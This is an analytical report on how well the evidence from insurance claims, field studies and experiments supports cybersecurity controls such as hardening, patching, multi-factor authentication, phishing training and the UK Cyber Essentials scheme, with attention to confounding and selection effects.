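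This comparison is loose because the study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. In the United States, one core has melted in somewhat more than 4,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, while the expected number at the study's rate is about 0.2. The chance of at least one melt at that rate is still about one in five, so the American record is consistent with the study's rate and with a much higher one.

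The count also depends on common causes. Five cores melted in the three accidents because the tsunami at Fukushima led to three of the meltdowns. Adding separate estimates for each reactor gives the right average number of melted cores only if each estimate includes the risk of a tsunami, and even then the total does not show that several cores may melt in the same accident.

Lower predicted rates are harder still to check, since 100 reactors that each have one core melt per 100,000 years would together have one per 1,000 years. Engineers can test inputs such as the failure rates of pumps and valves much better, because these parts fail often enough to count. The estimates for rare combinations of failures, and for earthquakes and floods larger than any on record, remain largely untested.

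Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. This is plausible, because plants can use an assessment to spend money on the pumps that matter most for safety. But American plants also changed their operator training, control rooms and inspections after Three Mile Island, and the accident record is not enough to separate the effect of the models from that of these changes.

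### Attackers look for the shared weakness

A pipe is no more likely to break on a day when both pumps are out of order, unless something links the two events, but an intruder can wait for such a day to break the pipe or can disable the pumps first. Touzet and colleagues use the term *threat modelling* only for risk models that include an adversary who intends harm. In such models, a β estimated from random faults can be far too low.

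A hypothetical firm keeps two backups of its data on separate servers. Its records contain 98 events in which one server failed alone and one in which both failed. The joint event accounts for two of the 100 server failures, so β is 0.02. If each backup is unusable one time in 100, the beta-factor model gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000 that both are unusable when the firm needs them.

The same administrator's password controls both servers. An intruder who steals it can delete both backups in one evening, which has never happened in the firm's records of disk faults and power cuts. If intruders obtain the password in 5% of attacks, both backups fail in at least 500 out of 10,000 attacks, about 170 times as often as the model predicted. Adding a third server under the same password would not change this, because the intruder could delete that backup too.

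Buying the second server from another manufacturer would not help either, because the shared weakness is the password. The firm could put one backup under a different administrator or keep it disconnected from the network. The benefit of a second administrator depends on how often an intruder who steals one password can also steal the other, and the firm's equipment records contain no data on that.

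## What cyber insurance claims show about controls

Nuclear engineers estimate how often equipment fails from decades of operating records. The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is the data held by insurers and brokers. A firm applying for cyber insurance usually fills in a questionnaire about its controls, and can file a claim if it later suffers a costly attack. An analyst with questionnaires and claims data for many firms can check whether those with a given control make fewer claims.

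Claims also measure harm more directly than most research data. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, point out that academic studies tend to count problems such as infected devices, which a security team may fix before the firm loses anything. Brokers are especially well placed to study claims because they arrange policies with many insurers and can pool the data.

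### Marsh McLennan's 2023 study

The broker Marsh McLennan, now called Marsh, asks its clients hundreds of questions about their security. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compares the answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It covers nine kinds of control that should make a successful attack less likely, and leaves out those that mainly limit the damage, such as backups.

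The analysts reduced each answer to yes or no and calculated a ratio for each question, which they called its *signal strength*:

*signal strength = chance of an event without the control ÷ chance of an event with it*

An event was either a paid claim or a notice to the insurer about an incident that caused no insured loss. The ratio therefore measures how often incidents happen and takes no account of their cost. These ten questions had the highest ratios:

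| Control | Signal strength | Firms that had it | Fewer events if all firms had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Managed administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Security operations centre, basic functions | 2.19 | 88% | 12% |
| High-severity flaws patched within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
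| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |
| Network intrusion detection | 1.67 | 88% | 7% |
| Critical flaws patched within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |
| Email attachments tested before delivery | 1.56 | 75% | 12% |
| Security operations centre, advanced functions | 1.56 | 85% | 8% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. If a share *a* of firms has a control with signal strength *R*, and the control causes the whole difference, then giving it to every firm would reduce events by

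*1 − 1 / (a + (1 − a)R)*

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but only 4% of firms lacked it, so there was little to gain across the group. Managing administrator rights has about half the ratio but more than three times the potential, because 65% of firms did not do it. A single firm that lacks both would still use the ratios to choose between them.

Across all industries, 9.6% of firms had an event during the year. If that figure and the adoption rates describe the same firms, about 45% of firms without hardening had an event, compared with 8% of firms with it. Firms that lack a control nearly every other firm has may well be weak in other ways too. There may also have been few such firms. Marsh McLennan gives no sample size or margin of error, but in a sample of 1,000 firms, only 40 would have lacked hardening, and the true ratio of the two event rates could plausibly have been from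 about 3.7 to 8.3.

Marsh McLennan warns that the ratios cannot be multiplied or added, because firms that have one control tend to have others. Multiplying the top five ratios would suggest that a firm with none of those five controls is 174 times as likely to have an event as a firm with all five. If the firm with all five had a 1% chance, the other would have a 174% chance, which is impossible.

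A control that does nothing can even have a good ratio if firms that use it also tend to use one that works. Some of the ratios are hard to explain as effects of the controls themselves. Patching high-severity flaws within a week has a ratio of 2.19, but patching critical flaws, which are more dangerous, has a ratio of only 1.57. One explanation is that the 24% of firms that patch high-severity flaws within a week have unusually good security teams. Multi-factor authentication, the login check used in earlier examples, had ratios of 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for sensitive data. Taken literally, these ratios mean that firms with the check had more events than firms without it. Firms that used it for both of those purposes and for remote access did better, with a combined ratio of 1.44.

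### The 2025 update

Marsh McLennan repeated the comparison with thousands of organisations in 2025. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms which regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. That is equivalent to a signal strength of about 1.15, far below the leading results of 2023.

The announcement ranks response planning fifth, behind hardening, endpoint detection and response, monitoring, and staff training. The Business Wire version of the release, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, omits hardening and ranks response planning fourth.

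Rehearsals do not block attacks, but Marsh argues that they make breaches rarer because planning leads firms to improve their other controls. Well-run firms may also be more likely to hold rehearsals in the first place. Similarly, in a 2022 ransomware study by Arete and Cyentia, 69% of victims that used multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that did not. Multi-factor authentication does not help a firm rebuild its systems, so Woods and Seymour, who discuss the study, suspect that it is a marker of more mature security in general.

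Other results concern how thoroughly firms use a control. *Endpoint detection and response* is software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Marsh found that each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with this software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a firm with full coverage is about 34% less likely to suffer a breach than one with none. Multi-factor authentication that resists phishing was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other kinds. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that good outcomes were more strongly linked to realistic, up-to-date phishing simulations than to the number of training sessions.

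In a passage about security operations centres quoted by Insurance Portal, the study said that quality "may be as important as the presence of controls themselves". News reports went further and presented the findings as showing that the quality of a control now matters more than whether a firm has it. The 2023 figures don't clearly support that stronger claim, since the question about an advanced operations centre had a lower ratio than the question about a basic one. However, the firms that answered no to the advanced question may have included some with a basic centre, which would narrow the gap between them and the firms that answered yes.

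The effect of having a control also becomes harder to study as more firms adopt it. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of firms with endpoint detection and response rose from 82% to 91% between the two studies, and multi-factor authentication became almost universal. When nearly every firm has a control, there are few firms without it to compare against, so a weak result doesn't mean that the control has stopped working. The share of firms with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, but part of that rise may come from a change in the question, because the 2023 figure counted only targets of seven days or less.

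### Coalition's claims data

Coalition, an insurer that also supplies security tools to its policyholders, linked claims to specific weaknesses in its 2023 claims report, as summarised by Woods and Seymour. Policyholders running *end-of-life* software, which its maker no longer updates, were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim as those without it, the largest difference in the report. Policyholders with one unresolved critical vulnerability of any kind were 33% more likely to make a claim. Old software may cause claims directly, because no patch exists for new flaws, but it may also be a sign that nobody is maintaining the firm's systems.

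The latest figures from Coalition (2026) cover more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Claims became 3% more frequent in 2025, while the average loss per claim fell by 19% to $116,000. *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) gives a claim rate of 1.54%. Multiplying this rate by the average loss gives an expected annual loss of about $1,800 per policyholder, roughly 17% less than the year before.

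Coalition attributes the smaller losses to businesses becoming better at limiting damage. Its figures are consistent with that, but a yearly trend could also result from changes in what attackers do or in which firms buy insurance. Chubb, another insurer, had mixed results for the same year. Its average claim fell from about $215,000 to $142,000 for small and medium-sized firms, but rose from $619,000 to $759,000 for mid-market firms and nearly doubled for large ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026).

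Shares of claims can mislead as well. Attackers targeted virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect to a firm's network from elsewhere, in 59% of Coalition's ransomware cases where investigators confirmed which technology the attackers had used. If 59% of policyholders have a VPN, we would expect that share even if VPNs made no difference to the risk of an attack. Testing whether they do requires comparing the claim rates of firms with and without one.

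### From scattered studies to a ranking

In *Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), Woods and Böhme reviewed academic research to find out which security measures reduce harm, and concluded that the existing evidence could not answer the question. Three years later, Woods and Seymour ranked security measures. They attribute the difference to including industry reports with access to private incident data, looking for results that recurred across studies, and the publication of more studies.

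Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Each study examines real organisations exposed to real attackers and compares their controls with outcomes that matter to the organisation. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 coefficients, which measure how strongly each control was associated with an outcome. Because the studies used different methods, a ratio of 2 in one could not be compared with a ratio of 2 in another, so they grouped similar controls and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies.

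*Attack surface management* ranked first. It means reducing the number of ways into a firm's systems, for example through hardening or closing unused network connections. *Patch cadence*, how quickly a firm installs security updates, ranked second. The evidence also linked monitoring, identity management and multi-factor authentication to fewer incidents, but didn't support a precise order among them.

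The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Marsh took part in three of the studies that support patching, so several results may draw on some of the same claims. The top category also combines different measures. Marsh asked about hardening in general, while university researchers looked at open connections or file-sharing, so a firm that accepts the ranking still has to work out which settings to change.

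Woods and Seymour found no evidence to support laws that require specific controls, mainly because the results seem to depend on how well a firm implements a control. They also argue that requiring firms to patch every flaw within a fixed number of days would waste effort, because attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws. They prefer measures such as the US government's public catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using.

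In their abstract, they go further and say that mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. The 18 studies do not establish this, because they compare firms with different controls and do not test the effect of a government mandate. Insurance claims from firms certified under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme provide more direct evidence.

The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Woods and Seymour acknowledge that most of the studies can show only correlation and that none was a randomised trial. Their ranking is a reasonable guide to what a firm should look at first, especially as there are good technical reasons to expect hardening and patching to work. But the ranking doesn't reliably show how much loss either would prevent, so the harder part of the 2021 question remains open.

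### Size, honesty and selection

Large firms have more computers, staff and money for attackers to target. Coalition's policyholders with more than $100 million in revenue had a claim rate of 5.72%, compared with 1.21% for those with less than $25 million. Larger firms can also afford more controls, and this confounding by firm size can hide a control's real benefit.

In an invented example, a control halves the yearly chance of a claim, from 8% to 4% at large firms and from 1.2% to 0.6% at small ones. Of 1,000 large firms, 80% have the control, as do 20% of 9,000 small firms. The claim rate is then about 1.65% among all firms with the control and 1.38% among those without it. Under Marsh McLennan's method, the control would have a signal strength of 0.84, the same as its result for multi-factor authentication on sensitive data. The 2023 study did not adjust for firm size, so its two ratios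 below one could have arisen this way.

A 2017 study of web hosting companies by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, also in the review, shows how much size can matter. The number of internet addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on its servers. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A company that hosts ten times as many sites will tend to have more bad ones even if each site is equally safe. Security can still matter, but anyone who ignores size can easily mistake its effect for the effect of a control.

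Firms report their own controls and have a reason to present themselves well. Marsh's *Cyber Self-Assessment Guide* says clients' completed answers can serve as a baseline application for cyber insurance. False claims to have a control usually make the control look less effective than it is. If a control halves the chance of an event from 10% to 5%, but a quarter of the firms that claim to have it do not, the measured rate among all firms claiming it is 6.25%, and the control appears to reduce the risk by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

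Scans from outside a firm avoid this problem. Bitsight's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* describes a study with Marsh McLennan that used uniform measurements of 365,000 organisations. But scans cover only systems visible from the internet and cannot detect whether staff read the logs or rehearse for a breach.

Insurers also decide which firms enter the claims data. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, Pain and Romanosky (2026) report that Allianz refused to cover an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access and had weak backups. They also summarise a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who used data from a large US broker and found that riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance. Applicants' own answers about their security helped predict which of them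 obtained cover, but scores from outside scans did not.

Insurers therefore seem to select firms using the same answers that researchers later compare with claims. This can distort the comparison even if every answer is true. Suppose an insurer accepts every firm that has a login check but accepts firms without one only if they have an excellent security team. The insured firms without the check are then unusually safe for other reasons, so the check looks less useful than it is.

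The timing of the answers also matters. A firm may install a control because it has just had an attack. If it fills in the questionnaire after that, the study records an attack at a firm that has the control, even though the attack came first.

### Who pays for the research

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell insurance, advice or security products. In *Cyber data, analytics, and modelling center of excellence*, Marsh offers to measure how much a technology company's product reduces risk and to prepare a public report of the findings. A technology company is unlikely to pay to publish a report that finds no benefit. Bitsight sells the security ratings that Marsh McLennan tested against incidents.

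Insurers have a financial reason to learn which controls work, since they pay the claims. Woods and Seymour also find it reassuring that the top-ranked measures are mostly routine maintenance, which is hard to sell as a product. They reported no conflict of interest, but the acknowledgements in Pain and Romanosky (2026) list Woods and Seymour under Coalition, whose claims report is among the 18 studies.

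### What a better test would need

A study can remove many of these problems by following the same firms over time. Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026), a study with the University of St. Gallen, does this to test the suspicion that insured firms attract more ransomware because attackers expect a payout. The researchers used more than a decade of data on clients with less than $1 billion in revenue. They grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends before any of them bought insurance, then compared buyers with non-buyers in the years after the purchase. They also adjusted for revenue, number of employees, industry and location.

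The study found no statistically significant increase in ransomware attacks among insurance buyers. Marsh concludes that buying insurance does not raise the risk, but the study could have missed a small increase.

No published claims study appears to have used this design to test individual controls. It would require knowing when each firm adopted each control, which a single questionnaire does not record. Even with those dates, a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of several controls adopted in the same year, as may happen when a firm hires a new head of security.

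Random assignment would deal with this. An insurer could offer a free control to half of its policyholders, chosen by lottery, and to the other half a year later. If the control halved claims from Coalition's rate of 1.54%, a one-year trial would need about 3,000 firms in each group to have the standard 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a 13% reduction, like the one Marsh associated with rehearsals, it would need about 56,000 in each group, or 112,000 in total, and Coalition has 100,000 policyholders. These figures assume that every firm accepts the offer. If only half did, a trial of a control that halves claims would need about 14,000 firms in each group.

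Evidence on how controls work together is scarcer still. A 2023 study by Gandal and colleagues, based on a survey of Israeli firms, examined six basic measures, including strong passwords, prompt updates, encryption and two-factor authentication. Firms that had all six were much less likely to report an attack in the past year (42% compared with 80%). Both the controls and the attacks were self-reported. Gandal and colleagues also did not publish separate effects for each measure, so a firm that already has five of the six cannot use this result to estimate the benefit of adding the last one.

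To learn how just two controls work together, an insurer would need four groups of firms: one with neither control, one with each control alone, and one with both. Suppose each control alone halves the yearly claim rate from 1.54% to 0.77%. If the controls work independently, firms with both would have a rate of about 0.39%, but if both stop the same attacks, the rate would stay at 0.77%. Telling these cases apart would take about 6,000 firms in each group, or 24,000 in all. A quarter of them would have to go without either control for a year.

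## Multi-factor authentication and phishing training in the field

Claims studies compare firms, while studies of a single control can compare accounts or employees, and the results can differ widely. In a Microsoft study of business accounts, multi-factor authentication reduced account takeovers by about 99%. In Marsh McLennan's 2023 data, firms that used it thoroughly had only about 31% fewer cyber events. The evidence on phishing training shows the opposite pattern. Firms that ran phishing tests had 43% fewer events in the Marsh data, but experiments on employees have found little or no benefit from the training that accompanies such tests.

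### Microsoft's study of business accounts

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied accounts on Azure Active Directory, a Microsoft service that manages employees' logins. The researchers started with accounts that Microsoft had reviewed for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists read the logs of a sample of sessions and decided whether an attacker had got in.

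Most takeovers never reach a reviewer, so Meyer and colleagues estimated the total with a method that epidemiologists use for under-reported events. In effect, they divided the number of confirmed takeovers by the estimated share that reviewers had caught.

| | Accounts with MFA | Accounts without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed takeovers | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share that reviewers caught | about 2.6% | about 0.2% |
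| Estimated total takeovers | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of all accounts taken over | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The last row gives the reduction in risk, which is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%. The study also reports that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but this is weak evidence of MFA's effect, because about 99% of accounts without it stayed secure too.

The 99.22% reduction depends heavily on the second row. The two groups of accounts were similar in size, so the confirmed cases alone show roughly a tenfold difference in risk. The rest of the reduction comes from the estimate that reviewers caught a share of compromised accounts about twelve times as large in the group with MFA. If they had caught the same share in both groups, the reduction would be about 91%.

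Employers decide which accounts need MFA, so accounts with and without it may also differ in other ways, such as password strength. Attackers who give up on protected accounts may also turn to unprotected ones, which would raise the takeover rate for unprotected accounts and make MFA look more effective than it is.

A second part of the study avoids most of these problems. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had tried the correct password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. This result hardly needs a comparison group, because a correct password is normally enough to enter an account without MFA. Codes and notifications from Microsoft's app stopped about 99% of attacks, and codes sent by text message stopped 98.3%. Meyer and colleagues call text messages 40.8% less effective than the app, but that figure compares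 the failure rates, which were 1.66% for text messages and about 1% for the app.

All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the service. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the meta-review by Woods and Seymour, also points out this source of bias.

### Google's study of hijacking attempts

Google asks for a second proof of identity when a login looks suspicious. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) examined how often these *login challenges* stopped real hijackers. Their records from early 2018 contain 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had singled out their victims. A challenge counts as successful if the attacker did not pass it.

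| Challenge | Stopped bots | Stopped phishers | Stopped targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's device | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – |
| Question about the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Question about the last login location | 100% | 10% | – |

The meta-review says that device-based checks in the study stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks, but these are the lowest figures in that class. Prompts did better, perhaps because they show the location and type of device behind the login, which can alert the owner to an attack. A text message contains only a code, which a victim may type into the phisher's fake page. Physical *security keys*, which check that the website is genuine, stopped every attack in the data, but the sample included only two targeted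 attacks on accounts that had them.

These rates describe single challenges, but a determined attacker may face several. Successful targeted attacks involved between one and nine challenges. If a text-message code had a 76% chance of stopping each attempt, independent of the others, an attacker who tried three times would have a 56% chance of getting in.

Login challenges also hinder legitimate users. In one of the study's experiments, only 35% of users on a familiar device or network completed the challenge, although they could skip it and still reach their account. This inconvenience gives firms a reason to exempt some staff or systems.

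### What the firm-level result measures

Marsh McLennan asked firms three questions about MFA. The question about remote access had the highest signal strength, a ratio of 1.25, which means that firms requiring MFA for remote access had 20% fewer events than firms that didn't. For firms that answered yes to all three questions, the ratio was 1.44, or 31% fewer events.

Marsh McLennan published only the ten questions with the highest ratios, plus those on MFA. Other controls may therefore have done worse than MFA, although the meta-review calls it the least effective of the eleven controls that Marsh tested.

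Part of the gap between 99% and 31% exists because the two studies count different things. Microsoft counted account takeovers, while Marsh McLennan counted all cyber events, including those that begin with a software flaw or a fraudulent invoice, where MFA cannot help if the attacker never logs in. If 31% of events begin with a stolen password and MFA stops 99% of those, it would reduce all events by about 31%, and both studies would be right.

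For ransomware, the share of attacks that thorough MFA could have prevented may be higher than 31%. Arete and Cyentia Institute's *Reining in Ransomware* (2022) found that 61% of attacks started through poorly secured remote access. Some of those attackers may have exploited software flaws instead of using passwords, but the figure is consistent with the remote-access question having the highest ratio of Marsh McLennan's three.

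### Accounts that the control misses

Firms often leave some accounts without MFA. If MFA stops 99% of attackers who have the correct password, and a firm has it on 90% of accounts, an attacker with the password to one random account gets in 10.9% of the time (90% × 1% + 10% × 100%). MFA therefore reduces the attacker's chance of success by 89%.

Attackers often have more than one password. The table assumes that these passwords belong to random accounts and that each login attempt succeeds or fails independently.

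| What the attacker has | No MFA | MFA on 90% of accounts | MFA on all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random password | 100% | 10.9% | 1% |
| 10 random passwords | 100% | 68.5% | 9.6% |
| 30 random passwords | 100% | 96.9% | 26% |
| 1 password, for an account of the attacker's choice | 100% | 100% | 1% |

An attacker who can choose which account to attack will pick an unprotected one. Against this attacker, protecting the first 90% of accounts with MFA leaves the chance of a break-in at 100%, and protecting the last 10% reduces it to 1%. A study of the firm's accounts would still find that MFA reduces the risk to each protected account by 99%. FAIR-CAM's warning about averaging coverage applies here because the firm's security depends on its weakest accounts.

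Recent incident data suggest that such gaps matter. According to the security company Sophos (2026), victims had MFA "in some capacity" in 97% of ransomware incidents that began with stolen login details. Widespread use of MFA would explain a high share, but this one is too high if MFA cuts a whole firm's risk by 99%. In that case, firms with MFA would make up 97% of victims only if 99.97% of all firms had it. Many of the victims had probably left some accounts without MFA, or their attackers had bypassed it.

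In *What nearly five years of claims data reveals about manufacturing cyber risk*, the insurer Resilience attributes about 26% of manufacturers' losses to misconfigured MFA and 8% to having no MFA. The claims date from March 2021 to February 2026. Resilience counts MFA as misconfigured if the firm set it up wrongly, did not enforce it on every account or left a way to bypass it.

These shares do not show that misconfigured MFA is worse than none. If 40% of the manufacturers had misconfigured MFA and 10% had none, the average loss per firm would be about a fifth lower for those with misconfigured MFA. The 26% also includes the most expensive incident in the data, a ransomware attack that Resilience attributes to the BlackCat group. Ransomware made up 12% of claims but 90% of losses, so a few cases can largely determine which failure appears most costly.

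Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) attributes a much smaller share of losses, 5.4%, to misconfigured authentication, gaps in privileged access control and payment control failures combined. That figure covers Resilience's clients in the first half of 2026. The two analyses cover different firms and periods, so both can be correct, but the 26% is not a general estimate of what misconfigured MFA costs.

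### Stronger attackers and other routes

The meta-review suggests that Marsh's clients may be large organisations that face more capable attackers. Google's data show that attackers' capability affects how often multi-factor authentication fails. Attackers beat text-message codes in 4% of phishing attempts and 24% of targeted ones, and they beat device prompts in 1% and 10% respectively.

Even so, stronger attackers could explain only part of the gap. If every event began with a stolen password, a check that stops 76% of attacks would give a ratio of about 4.2, far above Marsh McLennan's 1.44. For stronger attackers alone to explain the lower ratio, they would have to defeat MFA about 69% of the time.

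An attacker blocked by MFA may still succeed by another route, such as persuading an employee to send money or install malicious software. An account-level study would count the blocked login as a success for MFA anyway. If 60% of blocked attackers succeed by another route, MFA prevents only 40% of the attacks it seems to stop.

Resilience's insurance claims are consistent with such a shift. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that deception of employees lay behind 85.3% of losses between January and June 2026, compared with 17.7% two years earlier. But the figures do not show that MFA caused the shift, since the share could also rise because other losses fell. Ransomware still accounted for 73% of losses in 2026, so attackers did not simply replace it with fraud. Given the two shares, at least 58% of losses must have come from ransomware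 attacks that involved deception.

### What the ransom payments show

One way to test for confounding is to look at an outcome that the security control should not affect, which epidemiologists call a *negative control*. Ransom payment can serve as one in Arete and Cyentia's data, where victims with MFA paid less often than those without it (69% against 81%).

Cyentia Institute's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1*, which analyses 1,288 investigations, reports that victims were 12.5% less likely to pay even when they had MFA on only some accounts. This supports the meta-review's suggestion that MFA is a sign of a better-run firm. But MFA could also reduce payments directly, because using it on the system that manages backups could stop an intruder from deleting them and so help the firm recover without paying.

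Differences between industries may account for part of the gap. In Arete and Cyentia Institute's *Financial Services Sector Spotlight*, the share of victims that paid ranged from 56.8% to 84.3% across sectors. Among financial firms, 62.5% of those with MFA paid, almost the same as the 63.6% for the whole sector. Firms that had proved they could restore their systems paid in only 33.3% of cases. But the figure for financial firms with MFA is probably based on about 20 firms, too few to rule out a real difference.

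If firms with MFA are better run, the true reduction would be below 31%, so this kind of confounding cannot explain why Marsh McLennan found such a small effect. Confounding by firm size or industry could still hide a larger benefit. Financial firms, the meta-review's example, invest in the best controls but suffer many attacks because criminals target them. The Marsh data may contain both kinds of confounding, and the published ratios do not show which is stronger.

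Several modest effects could together produce Marsh McLennan's result without any confounding. Suppose half of all events begin with a stolen password. Attackers find an unprotected account in 30% of these cases, and MFA stops 99% of the rest. One in ten of the blocked attackers gets in by another route. MFA would then prevent about 31% of events (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.9), and its ratio would be about 1.45. Many other combinations give the same ratio, so a firm cannot decide from it alone whether to extend MFA to more accounts, switch to security keys or spend the money elsewhere.

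### Experiments with phishing training

Many firms send their employees simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Researchers can test this training with a true experiment because they can decide which employees see the page.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a test of a training page that researchers showed to only half of the participants. A specialised company had designed the page according to established guidelines. In the group that received training, 801 people clicked on two or more of the phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. If the groups were the same size, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The researchers concluded that such training may even make employees more susceptible to phishing.

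*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who fell for an email saw one of several kinds of training or none, depending on their group. The average failure rates of trained and untrained employees differed by less than two percentage points.

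Even a reliable difference of two percentage points may do little to protect a firm if an attacker needs only one employee to make a mistake. Suppose that 10% of untrained employees and 8% of trained ones would click on a certain email. If an attacker sends it to 20 people, the chance that at least one clicks is 88% without training and 81% with it. With 100 recipients, the chance is above 99.9% in both cases.

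These experiments make it doubtful that annual phishing tests themselves explain the ratio of 1.76 that Marsh McLennan reports for them, which is higher than its ratio for MFA. If the training barely changes how often employees click, it is unlikely to prevent the 43% of cyber events that the ratio would imply. A more plausible explanation is that firms that test their employees also do other things well.

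The comparison is not exact because Marsh McLennan asked whether firms ran phishing tests, while the experiments measured the effect of the training that followed. The untrained employees also received simulated emails. If those emails make everyone more careful, or teach staff to report suspicious messages sooner, both groups benefit and the experiments do not detect the improvement. Trained employees may also pass on what they learn to untrained colleagues, which would make the training look less effective than it is.

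### From clicks to losses

Random assignment avoids the confounding that affects the claims studies, but it does not show how much loss a click causes. After someone clicks on a real phishing email, an attacker may still have to obtain a password, get past MFA and find something worth stealing.

The value of training therefore depends on the firm's other controls. Suppose employees would give their passwords to phishers 100 times a year without training and 80 times with it. Without MFA, the training prevents 20 account takeovers a year. If every account has text-message codes that stop 96% of phishers, the same training reduces takeovers from 4 a year to 3.2.

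A larger trial in the same organisation would measure clicks more precisely but still reveal little about losses. A ransomware attack on a hospital harms trained and untrained employees alike, so the two groups have no separate losses to compare. Investigators could trace each attack to the employee who let it in, but one organisation has too few serious attacks for a useful comparison. To measure the effect on losses, researchers would have to assign the training to some organisations and not others.

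## Cyber Essentials: does a certified set of controls reduce losses?

Trials of phishing training test one control, but firms usually adopt controls in sets. Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic kinds of control, so its results could show whether a whole framework reduces losses. Officials say certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. That equals a signal strength of 12.5 in Marsh McLennan's terms, more than twice the broker's highest ratio for any single control. The published evidence does not show how much of this difference the scheme causes.

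### How certification works

The scheme grew out of investigations by CESG, a forerunner of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), into attacks on several large organisations. NCSC official Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, recalls that the attackers were capable but their techniques were not cutting-edge. CESG judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped them:

- *Firewalls* limit which services people can reach from the internet.
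- *Secure configuration* removes weaknesses and unneeded functions from computers and network devices.
- *User access control* gives accounts only to authorised people, with only the access they need.
- *Malware protection* stops known malware and untrusted software from running.
- *Security update management* fixes known flaws for which an update exists.

The scheme focuses on prevention and leaves out recovery, so it should mainly make losses rarer, not smaller.

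The scheme launched in 2014, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) now operates it with the NCSC. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describes its two levels. For the standard certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, its board signs it off, and an outside assessor reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year, and the government requires them for some contracts.

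UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million can also get free insurance if they certify their whole organisation, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page from IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The policy pays up to £25,000 in total.

CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) uses official counts to estimate uptake. Organisations obtained 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, about 20% more than in the year before, and 15,185 of them went on to Cyber Essentials Plus. For UK businesses with at least 250 employees, the number of certificates was about 52% of the number of businesses, but for those with one to nine employees it was only 1.4%. True uptake is somewhat lower because one organisation can hold several certificates.

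### A test against 200 software flaws

The best-known test of the five controls first appeared in a government-funded report, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015). People usually cite the results from a later article, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019). The researchers drew 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 in a public list for 2013 and 2014, then studied the networks of a finance company, a specialist scientific company, a web developer and a hospitality business.

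These four firms were real and only the controls were hypothetical, although *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* calls the firms hypothetical. The researchers interviewed each firm, reviewed its systems and worked out which flaws applied to it. Without attacking the networks, two researchers then judged independently whether the five controls would deal with each flaw if the firm had them.

Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm:

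| Judgement | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

The first two rows add up to the often-quoted 98.5%. But 38 of the 40 partly mitigated flaws stay open until the product's maker releases an update, and the firm can do little to speed that up. Many firms use the same products, so one late update can leave them all exposed at once.

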